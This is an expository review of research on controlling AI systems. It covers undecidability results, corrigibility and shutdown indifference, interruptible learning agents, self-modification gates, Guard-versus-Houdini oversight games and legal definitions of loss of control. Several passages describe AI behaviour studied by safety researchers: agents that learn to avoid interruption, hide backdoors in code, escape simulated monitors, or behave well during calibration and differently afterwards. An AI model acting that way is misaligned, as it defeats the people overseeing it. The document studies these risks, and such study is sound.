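Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) extend the first theorem in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, which treats a robot's behaviour as an infinite stream of interactions. They prove a version of Rice's theorem for robots, and claim that a verifier also cannot decide whether a robot has a given non-trivial semantic property by interacting with it for a finite time. For example, a robot that has stood still for a thousand cycles may stand still forever, or it may start to act in the next one.

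Verification in these papers means giving a correct verdict on every robot, and in most of the results the verdict covers the robot's whole future. Brcic and Yampolskiy are right to mark "unverifiability of robot ethics" as proven in their table, but we can't infer from that entry whether people can stop a robot. The 2022 paper opens with a warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that we had better be quite sure of the purpose we give to machines "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere". A verdict on a machine's whole future is most needed when nobody can interfere with the machine later.

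### Monitoring as foresight

Yampolskiy uses "monitoring" in another sense in his 2024 paper *On Monitorability of AI*. He argues that people can't monitor advanced AI accurately enough to predict certain capabilities before they appear, because these systems are complex, human understanding is limited, and new abilities can emerge that nobody planned.

Yampolskiy's claim is about forecasting. A smoke detector doesn't monitor a house in this sense, because it reacts to smoke and can't predict a fire. Even if he is right, a monitor can still block a forbidden action by a system with abilities nobody predicted. The limit of 10 units an hour applies however capable the pump's program becomes, as long as the monitor remains isolated from it.

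His argument does matter for writing the rules. Suppose the people writing a rulebook believe that a program can only play chess, but it can also send e-mail. They probably won't have included a rule about e-mail. A list of permitted actions works better here than a list of forbidden ones, because it excludes e-mail even if nobody thought of it. But it also excludes new abilities that would have been useful. So unforeseen capabilities make it harder to combine safety with usefulness, but they don't make monitoring impossible unless monitoring has to include predicting them.

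### Corrigibility

In the oversight described so far, the monitor does everything, and it doesn't matter whether the program cooperates. People would also like a very capable AI to accept intervention. Several definitions of control address this, and most of them focus on shutdown.

Soares and colleagues, whose work on indifference to shutdown Haider discusses, introduced the best-known definition in *Corrigibility* (2015). An AI is corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. They set four requirements:

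- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even if it modifies itself or builds new systems.

The requirements concern how the AI treats attempts to correct it. An AI that meets them could still be unsafe in its other actions, and its programmers could still make bad corrections.

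To study the problem mathematically, Soares and colleagues give an AI two utility functions, Uₙ for normal work and Uₛ for shutting down. If the AI simply switched from one to the other when someone pressed the button, it would have a reason to prevent the press whenever it expected more utility from working, and to cause one whenever it expected more from shutting down. So they add a correction θ to the utility after a press:

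θ = E[Uₙ if nobody presses] − E[Uₛ if somebody presses]

If the AI expects a utility of 100 from continuing and 5 from shutting down, θ is 95, so it expects 100 either way. This is the indifference that Haider discusses, and it fails the third requirement because, as she argues, the AI may let the button break. Soares and colleagues conclude that none of the proposals they examined meets all their demands and that the problem remains wide open, but they don't prove that no corrigible AI can exist.

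### Learning from interruptions

A machine that learns from experience can come to avoid interruptions even if nobody gave it a reason to at the start. Orseau and Armstrong analysed this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside, and fetching earns a larger reward because it is more important. But it often rains, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside.

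Suppose sorting earns 7 points, fetching earns 10, and the robot gets nothing if somebody carries it in, which happens on half of its trips. On average, going outside earns

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

The robot therefore learns to stay indoors and sort boxes, although its owner wanted it to fetch them. It might also learn to keep away from the person who carries it.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it learns to do in the long run. It should end up with the behaviour that would be best if nobody were ever going to interrupt it. They prove that a standard method called Q-learning already has this property, while another, called Sarsa, needs a small change. Both learn how much an action is worth by adding the reward r they have just received to the estimated value of what comes next:

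Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)
Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the action that actually followed)

Here γ is the weight given to future rewards. If γ is 1 and going through the door earns no reward by itself, Q-learning gives going outside a value of 10, because fetching boxes is the robot's best option there. Sarsa gives it a value of 5, because its estimate includes the times when somebody carried the robot in. Orseau and Armstrong modify Sarsa to leave those forced actions out of the estimate.

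The agent must still get enough experience without interruptions, since a robot that someone carries inside every time never learns the value of fetching boxes. The person may interrupt it with increasing probability, but that probability must approach certainty slowly enough for the robot to keep exploring.

They extend the result to an ideal learner too powerful for any computer to run, in computable, deterministic environments. So at least in this model, a system can be very good at learning and still be interruptible. But the theorem doesn't show that the button works or that anybody presses it in time. It also doesn't cover a system that resists interruption for reasons other than what it has learned about rewards from being interrupted.

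### Obedience without undue influence

People could lack control of an AI even if it always shut down when told to. Suppose an insulin pump always stops when the patient presses "off", but its display shows a healthy blood sugar level whatever the true level is. The patient won't know when she needs to press the button, so having it doesn't help her.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, start from a description of corrigibility in which the AI follows a human overseer's instructions and doesn't influence the overseer inappropriately. They formally define one variant, shutdown instructability, and prove that if an AI has this property, it shuts down when it should, people keep their autonomy, and the user comes to no harm.

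Obedience alone can't show that shutdown prevents harm. For shutdown to protect a patient using a pump, the pump has to stop when she presses "off", she has to press it whenever continuing would harm her, and stopping must not harm her. The second condition depends partly on the patient, who may be asleep. Any proof that shutdown prevents harm therefore has to assume or establish something about the person at the button as well as the machine.

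Under this definition, people must be able to tell, when they need to decide, whether letting the AI continue is a mistake. This is demanding, but it differs from advance prediction because they don't have to know what the AI will do next year.

### A proof with a time limit

In 2025, Aran Nayebi offered a design with a proof of corrigibility in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. Instead of one overall goal, his agent has five separate ones, in strict order of priority:

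1. deferring to people
2. preserving their access to the off switch
3. telling the truth
4. having little impact on its surroundings
5. doing its task

He weights the higher goals so heavily that no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. For example, if the agent can earn at most 1 point for its task over the whole run and loses at least 2 points for ignoring a shutdown order, it never gains by ignoring the order. This works only because the points it can earn for the task are limited.

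Nayebi first proves that the agent is corrigible in a single-round game where neither the agent nor the person has complete information. He then extends the guarantee to many steps and to agents that create other agents. In this extended version, the probability that the agent violates a safety property stays below a bound, though not necessarily at zero, even if the agent has learned its five goals slightly wrong and plans slightly less than optimally. The proof can't show that the five goals, as written or trained, mean what people want them to mean.

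He adds an impossibility result for agents that an adversary has modified. No algorithm can decide, for every such agent, whether it will *ever* violate corrigibility, because an algorithm that could would also solve the halting problem. But the question becomes decidable if it concerns only a fixed number of steps T:

| Question | Can one algorithm answer it for every modified agent? |
|---|---|
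| ∃t Violates(t) | No |
| ∃t ≤ T Violates(t) | Yes |

The same division separates the general harming problem from the question of whether a program does harm in its first T steps. Nayebi calls the second case a "decidable island" and shows that people can certify an agent's safety there in randomised polynomial time. The work then grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem, and the procedure uses random choices, which usually means accepting a small chance of error.

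Here too, people would have to stop the agent after T steps or certify it again. This is a problem for anyone who wants to release an AI without further supervision, but defining control as oversight already assumes that somebody stays involved. The undecidability result is therefore a weak objection to control in this sense, although it rules out a permanent certificate that works for every modified agent.

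### Controllability and the law

Other recent definitions cover the people and software around a system as well as the system itself. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, call an AI system controllable if people can reliably stop, overrule, redirect or restrict it with explicit signals while it runs. Without such a signal, the system should remain as useful as before. They list five properties that a controllable system needs.

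- **Authority:** signals of higher priority prevail over the user's task and the AI's own plans.
- **Interruptibility:** the system stops in time when somebody triggers a stop, and doesn't carry on with the same plan by other means.
- **Runtime enforceability:** the restrictions bind the system during use, whatever its training encouraged it to do.
- **Persistence:** a restriction stays in force over a long task.
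- **Auditability:** people can inspect a record of what happened and why.

The clause about usefulness resembles the permission clause in the definition of containment, but it is much easier to satisfy because it only requires the system to work normally whenever nobody has sent a signal, which is easy to determine. The permission clause requires the system to be free to run whenever it is in fact harmless, and nobody may be able to determine that. The paradoxical order "Disobey!" is not a problem either, since the definition only requires the system to respond to signals that stop, override, redirect or restrict it.

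The word "reliably" leaves open how often a signal may fail. If it meant "in every possible case", the definition would describe complete control, and a single failure would show that people didn't have it. Li and colleagues don't explicitly ask for complete control, and they present their framework as a target for designers that nobody has yet fully built. They argue that training an AI to want the right things is necessary but not enough, because people need some authority over it when the training proves inadequate.

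Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts a similar idea into law. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". This oversight is meant to "prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, so a system can comply even if some risk remains.

The article also requires that overseers be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on machines. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. For systems that identify people remotely by their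 faces or other bodily features, the article forbids anyone, with some exceptions, to act on an identification until at least two people have separately confirmed it.

Overseers have to understand the system's "relevant" capacities and limitations, which for an insulin pump would include how much insulin it can deliver and how its sensor can fail. They don't have to predict everything the system will do or prove that its program will never make a mistake.

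Article 14 requires the stop button to let the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The mathematical definitions can easily hide this requirement, because many of them treat stopping as harmless. A chess program can stop safely at any point, but cutting off the supply from an insulin pump can be dangerous within hours. A safe stop for the pump might mean switching to a low fixed dose and sounding an alarm until somebody comes.

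## Control with an allowed probability of failure

A safe stop can also fail, for example because the pump's alarm has a flat battery. The law allows some risk of this, and Alfonseca and colleagues seem to as well. They write that in the best case people will have to deal with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They present this as a limitation, but an engineer might welcome it, since a bridge with an arbitrarily small chance of collapse is as safe as anyone could want. Such an error rate could amount to control or to failure, depending on what counts as an error and whether anyone can achieve the rate.

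An error rate of 1% could mean that a checker misjudges 1% of all possible programs, always the same ones. It could also mean that the checker tosses coins and has a 1% chance of error on each program, whichever program it receives. If p is a program and ε the allowed rate, the two requirements are

Average over all p of Pr(the checker is wrong about p) ≤ ε

∀p Pr(the checker is wrong about p) ≤ ε

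A checker can satisfy the requirement about the average and still be hopeless on a few programs.

### Halting on almost all programs

If only the average matters, an undecidable problem can be decidable in almost all cases. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, prove this for the halting problem on one standard kind of Turing machine. The machine has n states and a head that reads and writes 0s and 1s on a tape, which has a left edge and extends forever to the right. If the head moves left from the first cell, it falls off the tape and the computation ends, but they don't count this as halting.

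Their algorithm runs an n-state program for at most n steps. If the program halts or falls off the tape before entering any state twice, the algorithm gives an answer. Otherwise it gives none. As n grows, the share of n-state programs for which it gives an answer approaches 100%.

The algorithm succeeds because nearly all programs crash by moving the head off the edge of the tape, and it may have no answer for the few that do something interesting. When a randomly chosen program enters a state for the first time, it is equally likely to move the head left or right, so at first the head wanders at random. George Pólya showed in 1921 that a random walk that starts at the edge is certain to fall off eventually. Exactly half of all programs crash at the first step, and among programs with many states, about 62.5% crash within three steps.

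Hamkins and Miasnikov acknowledge that their proof fails for a tape that is infinite in both directions, because such a tape has no edge for the machine's head to fall off. For machines of every kind, they prove only that an algorithm can decide whether a program halts for some positive share of programs. About 13.5% of programs (1/e²) contain no instruction to halt, so an algorithm can safely answer that these never will. They also point out that if any text counted as a C++ program, almost every program would be trivial because it would contain a syntax error.

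*Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) avoids such accidents by considering only "optimal" programming languages. A language is optimal if its shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest one in any other language. The paper proves that in an optimal language, every algorithm for the halting problem fails on a share of programs that stays above some positive number as the programs get longer.

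The proof uses Hₙ, the number of programs of at most n bits that halt. In an optimal language, no description much shorter than n bits can determine Hₙ, even given n. Suppose an algorithm for deciding whether programs halt failed on only about one program in 2ᵈ. Counting its "yes" answers would give Hₙ to within roughly 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ, and about n − d more bits would correct the count. If d were large, this would describe Hₙ in far fewer than n bits, which is impossible. So d has an upper limit, which sets a minimum share of failures.

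Bienvenu and colleagues also find a single positive failure rate that every algorithm, even a randomized one, reaches again and again as programs get longer. So for halting in an optimal language, "arbitrarily small" is too optimistic if the failure rate is measured as a share of all programs.

However, they count giving no answer as a failure, so a cautious checker fails in this sense whenever it returns "don't know". The theorem limits how many programs such a checker can classify, but it doesn't make the checker unsafe.

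### Programs that nobody drew at random

The average failure rate over all programs is also a poor measure of safety when somebody is choosing the programs, as a superintelligence might. Just as a burglar can check every window for one that is unlocked, whoever chooses the programs can look for those on which control fails, even if they are rare.

We therefore need the stricter requirement, a small chance of error on every program. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that a checker can't meet it in general. They study gates, which are automated procedures that decide whether an AI may replace itself with a modified version. An ideal gate would accept all improvements and no other modifications. But any gate that always finishes fails on some modified version that does the opposite of what the gate predicts, like the program D in Turing's proof.

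They then allow the gate to toss coins and to be wrong about each candidate with a probability of up to one third. This doesn't make the gate possible. If it always finishes, an ordinary program can go through every possible sequence of tosses, add up the probabilities and choose the more probable answer. That answer is always right, so the program would be the perfect gate that can't exist. The same reasoning applies to any error rate below one half.

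Tolerating errors does not by itself make an undecidable question decidable if the tolerance has to hold for every program. It does help to tolerate errors in only one direction, as a cautious checker does when it may wrongly reject a program but never wrongly accepts one. Moser and colleagues show that a gate which requires a valid proof of improvement must reject infinitely many real improvements, but these rejections slow progress without reducing safety.

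Moser and colleagues also consider hiding the gate from the AI. The AI then can't read the gate's code to build the candidate that defeats it. That candidate still exists, though, and the AI may learn to predict the gate's decisions by watching what it accepts. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program that is guaranteed to finish. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop.

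### The case for certainty

Yampolskiy would reject even a very small rate of false approvals. He thinks society won't tolerate mistakes from very capable machines, even if people doing the same work make more of them. He also says "there is no such thing as partial safety" when the survival of humanity is at stake.

Humanity either survives or it doesn't, but that doesn't make all probabilities of extinction above zero equally bad. A patient also either survives an operation or dies, and she would much rather have a 1% chance of dying than a 50% chance.

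His comparison with cryptography doesn't support a demand for certainty either. Cryptographers consider the worst case by assuming a clever attacker who knows how the system works, but they accept some probability that this attacker succeeds. For example, an attacker has a chance of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ of guessing a cipher's 128-bit key at the first attempt, and nobody calls the cipher insecure for this reason.

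Yampolskiy has also compared permanent control with a perpetual motion machine, in an interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract the arguments from the podcast's interviews and sort their premises by type. They reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

- A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible, and permanent control of a superintelligence would require a "perpetual safety machine".
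- To guarantee permanent safety, people would have to write the most complex software ever without a single bug, and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.
- Nobody has ever managed this with complex software. (He left this premise unsaid, and Koçak and colleagues supplied it.)
- AI systems keep improving, will eventually modify themselves, and come into contact with malicious people.
- With existential risks, there is no second chance.
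- Formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it.
- A system that modifies itself can store parts of its code elsewhere, so no guarantee about its properties lasts.
- The problem of controlling superintelligence is therefore effectively unsolvable in the long run.

The analogy with perpetual motion is the weakest part. Physicists rule out perpetual motion because it would violate the conservation of energy, but no known law sets a minimum for the yearly chance that a machine escapes control. A perpetual motion machine also has to run without any supply of energy, whereas control that people keep maintaining is more like a clock that can run for centuries because somebody winds it every week. Yampolskiy quotes Ashby's comparison of his own law of requisite variety to the conservation of energy. Ashby says the impossibility of perpetual motion seemed merely negative at first,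 but recognising it was of the greatest value to engineers.

The premises about bugs and verification support only the claim that nobody can be certain. Most bugs don't kill anyone, and verification that "approaches" certainty could leave a risk small enough to accept. The premise about code stored elsewhere gives the argument more support, because it describes how a proof about a program can stop applying to the system people are running. But it doesn't show that this must happen to every design, including those whose hardware loads only verified code.

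The remaining premise, that there would be no second chance, is the strongest. Aircraft are safe partly because investigators have learned from thousands of crashes, but nobody could learn from an extinction. This justifies a far lower allowed probability of failure than for aircraft, and great suspicion of anyone who claims to have achieved it. It doesn't justify demanding zero, which no action can satisfy, including the decision not to build AI. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) retells an apocryphal story in which the physicist Arthur Compton and his colleagues estimated the chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. In the story, they put it below 3 in 100,000, and Compton supported the test. Someone who thinks this was reckless can object that his threshold was too high without demanding a threshold of zero.

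Koçak and colleagues compare Yampolskiy with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argued on the same podcast that catastrophic risks are manageable. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually and people to counter each new danger as it appears, much as they developed spam filters in response to spam. Koçak and colleagues report that both men consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. The two disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people can recover from its failures, questions that proofs about programs can't answer.

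### Adding up small risks

Yampolskiy's concern about permanence deserves a calculation, because small risks do add up. Suppose an AI has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each time it acts, independently of its other actions. The probability of at least one catastrophe in a million actions is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

A busy system could take a million actions in a day, so a rate that sounds tiny can be intolerable.

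But the risk need not stay constant. If it is 1% in the first year and halves every year, the total can never exceed

1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%

even if the system runs for ever. This bound doesn't require the failures to be independent.

It isn't enough for the risk to fall towards zero. Suppose it is 1% in the first period, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. The sum of these risks grows without limit, so if the failures are independent, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, though it may take a very long time.

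| Risk in period n | Total risk after 100 periods | After a million periods | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| 1% / n | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 1%, then half as much each period | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If control must last forever, the second system is as uncontrollable as the first. But anyone planning for the next hundred years would much prefer it to the first, and might see little difference between it and the third.

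Engels and colleagues express the constant case as a half-life, the time after which the chance of still being in control has dropped to one half. If p is the probability of losing control on each occasion and τ the time between occasions, the half-life is

τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

If people take the risk once a year, a 10% chance of failure each time gives a half-life of about 6.6 years, and a 1% chance gives about 69 years. Taking the risk less often also lengthens the half-life. If people let an AI redesign itself once every ten years instead of every year, and each redesign is as risky as before, the half-life becomes ten times as long.

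Two complications point in opposite directions. Failures are often not independent. If a million actions all depend on the same flaw, then either they all go wrong or none does, and the chance of a catastrophe could be much closer to one in a million than to 63%. On the other hand, the estimate of the risk may itself be wrong. Suppose engineers calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that they have made a serious mistake and that the true risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about

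0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1%

or a million times what they calculated. For dangers that nobody has experienced, doubts of this sort may outweigh everything in the calculation.

So the question is whether the risk in each period can fall fast enough, and whether anyone could know that it does. The risk might fall, for example as people learn from near misses and develop better methods of checking, or it might rise as the systems become more capable and people rely on them more. The undecidability theorems can't be used to tell which will happen, because they contain no rates.

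### What an impossibility proof would have to show

According to Yudkowsky, as quoted by Yampolskiy, a proof that AI with stable goals is impossible must rule out a "bounded low cumulative failure probability over many rounds of self-modification". The proof must therefore show that no design can both keep the total risk of failure over all the rounds small and let people know that it is small.

The theorem by Moser and colleagues doesn't meet the standard. An AI behind a gate that rejects every modification has stable goals because it never changes. If the gate instead requires proofs, the AI may change many times without ever accepting a bad modification, provided that the proof system is sound and the score measures the right thing.

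Moser and colleagues show why that last condition matters by constructing a series of updates in which a gate makes no mistakes by its own measure while the AI gets steadily worse. Suppose a benchmark contains ten tasks with a time limit. At first the AI can solve all ten, but too slowly, so it scores 0. Each update makes it fast enough on one task but unable to do another. The gate accepts each update because the score rises by one. After five updates, the AI scores 5 and can solve only five tasks. The example involves no adversary and no program that refers to itself. The remedy is to repeat the test occasionally with a longer time limit, but Moser and colleagues don't know how fast such losses can grow if the AI adapts to the schedule of tests.

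The result that comes closest to Yudkowsky's standard is by Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*. Let δₙ be the probability that a gate accepts an unsafe modification in round n, and TPRₙ the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires

Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞

The risks must have a finite total, and the gate must keep accepting improvements forever, so it can't succeed by rejecting everything. Requiring a finite total is weaker than requiring a low one, so a proof that even a finite total is impossible is a stronger result.

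Scrivens proves that some gates can't satisfy both conditions. These gates measure certain features of a modification and classify it as safe or unsafe. If safe and unsafe modifications overlap in these features, a stricter threshold keeps out more unsafe modifications but also more safe ones. Under some technical assumptions, if δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p > 1, the gate accepts only a finite number of improvements on average.

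Suppose an AI proposes a million modifications and the values of δₙ may add up to at most 1, so that δₙ can average one in a million. If the feature is normally distributed and the averages for safe and unsafe modifications are one standard deviation apart, the best possible classifier at that δₙ accepts only about 87 in every million safe modifications. If the total may be at most 0.01, which is closer to what most people would call control, it accepts about two in every million, according to Scrivens's formula.

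Scrivens acknowledges an exception to the theorem. If the risks fall more slowly but still have a finite total, as with 1/(n ln² n), a classifier may satisfy both conditions, although it will accept improvements very slowly.

More importantly, Scrivens shows that the theorem does not apply to gates that verify safety. One such gate starts from settings of the AI that are known to be safe and calculates how far they can move before the AI's behaviour could become unsafe. It accepts any modification within that distance, so δₙ is zero while TPRₙ is not. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the gate accepted 35.2% of safe modifications. Its guarantee depended on an estimate of how sharply the model's behaviour can change, and Scrivens could prove the guarantee without such estimates only when far fewer settings were adjustable. The guarantee also covers only dangers that someone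 has defined mathematically. The paper therefore rules out one way of keeping the cumulative risk finite but describes another, which an impossibility proof of Yudkowsky's kind would also have to rule out.

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers guarantees that a system which learns from examples will probably make few errors on new ones. It shows that these guarantees survive self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity of the models that the system can turn itself into. Although this result is about accuracy rather than safety, it identifies a restriction that designers can impose, as one would hope a theory of control would do. Yampolskiy's worst case, a superintelligence that improves itself without limit, would lose these guarantees if improvement requires ever more complex models.

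Nobody has therefore proved what Yudkowsky asked for, nor has anyone proved the opposite for a realistic superintelligence. For example, Nayebi proved his bound on the probability that an agent violates corrigibility only for agents whose goals and errors satisfy his assumptions.

### Measured oversight

Some researchers have begun to measure how often oversight succeeds. Engels and colleagues note that American rules require fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of nuclear reactor core damage, while most claims about AI oversight have been qualitative. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight.

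In Mafia, one player secretly belongs to the Mafia and the five villagers must identify that player. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a third decides which is right. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program, which must still pass its normal tests, and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months. The Guard plays the company's monitor, and another model narrates the events and decides whether the AI escaped.

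Engels and colleagues rate the players with the Elo system from chess. If E_G is the Guard's rating in a game and E_H the Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

so a Guard whose rating in the game is 400 points lower wins about one time in eleven. Each model also has a general rating, based on how people judge its answers in Chatbot Arena, a public comparison of language models. Engels and colleagues then fit lines that relate general ability to skill as a Guard or a Houdini.

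They use these lines to predict the success of nested oversight, in which people don't rely on a weak model to watch a much stronger one directly. The weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Two steps with a 90% chance each, for example, give

0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

The predictions are for a strongest model 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, with the best number of steps.

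| Game | Predicted success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Even the figure for Debate is poor, because a judge tossing a coin would be right half the time. The predicted rates generally fall further for larger gaps. Accepting some probability of failure therefore doesn't guarantee a comfortable level of control.

The games suggest that the design of the oversight matters. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better, while more capable Houdinis hardly improved. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more from general ability than Guards did, because more of the Houdinis' backdoors worked. Guards were no less likely to notice a working backdoor when a more capable model had written it.

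These numbers are a long way from the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. The percentages in the table are extrapolations from the fitted lines, and they assume that the steps don't affect one another. The Houdinis were models such as GPT-4o, which are well behind those of 2026, and they misbehaved because the researchers had told them to. A model that can describe an escape in a story may be unable to carry one out, and the backdoors were often obvious to people. The games also measure only one of two factors:

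Pr(AI escapes) = Pr(AI tries) × Pr(AI succeeds if it tries)

In the games, the Houdini always tries. Training might reduce the probability that a system tries to a small value, but nobody has a reliable way to measure that probability for a system more capable than its overseers.

A more recent proposal, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), would set the allowed rate of failure beforehand. It describes a protocol with formal guarantees for overseeing AI agents that take many actions in a row. The protocol combines cautious decision rules with conformal methods, which use past cases to choose a threshold that keeps future errors below a chosen rate. Such guarantees usually assume that future cases resemble past ones. This assumption is reasonable for an agent that makes unintentional mistakes, but an agent that behaves well during calibration and differently afterwards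 would violate it.

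## Loss of control as risk researchers and official reports define it

People may have to stop an agent that behaves differently after calibration, and officials who plan for such cases ask whether people could regain control of it. The *International AI Safety Report*, which reviews the research for policymakers, defined loss-of-control scenarios in its January 2025 edition as ones in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The February 2026 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes them as scenarios in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

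Suppose people could stop a runaway AI only by shutting down every power station on a continent for a month. The older wording excludes this case because there is a clear path to regaining control, but the newer one includes it because that path is ruinous. If instead one simple command would stop the AI but nobody knew about it, the older wording would count this as a loss of control because nobody would have a clear path. Under the newer wording, it would depend on whether the cost of regaining control includes finding the command. Both wordings remain in use, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps "no clear path".

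The January 2025 edition also defined control itself as the ability to oversee an AI system and adjust or halt its behaviour if it acts in unwanted ways. This is close to oversight at runtime. Control in this sense doesn't require a correct verdict on every program, full prediction or obedience to paradoxical orders, so proofs that these are unattainable don't show that people will lose it. Chin and colleagues mention an argument that humanity never controlled AI and so cannot lose control of it. That conclusion follows naturally if control means Haider's complete control.

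The word "anyone" matters too. If *h* is a person or group, an AI is outside anyone's control if

∀h ¬Controls(h, AI)

A superintelligence that faithfully served one dictator would not meet this condition, however bad it was for everybody else.

### Severity and persistence

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the newer definition on the grounds that it limits the term to catastrophic or existential cases. But the definition mentions only how hard it is to regain control. A program that copied itself from computer to computer and could never be fully deleted would meet it, even if the program only posted harmless messages. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that cases in which people can't regain control will vary in severity.

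The term "loss of control" now appears in a Californian bill, a proposed American federal law and the policies of AI companies, but Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* says that decision-makers lack a shared understanding of what it means. A report listed there, by Stix and colleagues, proposes a taxonomy based on how much harm results and how difficult the harm is to interrupt. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises its three categories. A "deviation" is low on both scales, "bounded" loss of control is severe but easy to interrupt, and "strict" loss of control is high on both. As summarised, the taxonomy has no category for loss of control that does little harm but is difficult to interrupt.

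### Passive and active loss

In active loss of control, an AI undermines human control, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions over to AI and stop checking them, either because the decisions have become too complex, opaque or fast to check or because people trust the system. Competition can push people to do this, since a company that reviews every decision may fall behind one that doesn't.

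The Singapore Consensus counts both active and passive loss of control. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covers only active loss in its section on loss of control, with a footnote that refers readers to a later section on human autonomy for passive loss. That later section reports a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they began using AI support. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

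Neither result is a loss of control by the report's definition, because a hospital can retrain its doctors. But the first shows how a task can become harder to take back even when the machine doesn't resist. If this went on until nobody could run a power grid by hand, regaining control might well be extremely costly. So passive loss can meet the 2026 definition, even though the report's section on loss of control sets it aside.

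Assessing active and passive loss of control requires different evidence. According to the report, active loss requires an AI with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. A person may also cause active loss by deliberately building or instructing an AI to undermine control. Passive loss doesn't require the AI to deceive or resist anyone, so tests for deception can't measure how likely it is.

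### The European code of practice

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes loss of control as the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) locates it in the code's Appendix 1.4, as one of four categories of risk that require particular attention. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation.

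According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers following the code must always assess these four risks, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they must reduce it and repeat the process until it is. They don't have to prove that they will never lose control, so an AI under partial control can satisfy the code, as it can satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. How much control the code guarantees depends on what level of risk counts as acceptable.

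### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues object that most writers on the subject ask whether people can constrain an AI and too seldom ask whether people can still get what they need. They point out that a farmer who can't cook goes hungry even after a great harvest. They therefore define control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them.

An "entity" is whoever sets the goals. It can be a person, a company, a government or a loose community, such as the mathematicians who published together under the name Nicolas Bourbaki. An AI can also be an entity if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious. An entity achieves its goals through a "system", and the two may overlap. For example, the American government set the goal of putting a man on the moon and was also part of the system of up to 400,000 workers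 that did it.

Control has four requirements, which Chin and colleagues illustrate with a delivery company, among other examples:

- **Setting and resetting goals.** If bad weather closes a road, the company must be able to choose another means of transport or cancel the delivery.
- **A working control loop.** It must be able to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene.
- **Requisite variety.** Besides having the responses that Ashby's law demands, it must actually use them. A powerful heater that its owner never turns up won't keep a room warm in a blizzard.
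- **Aligned goals.** The drivers' goals must fit the company's wherever the two meet. A driver's wish to learn the guitar in his free time is irrelevant.

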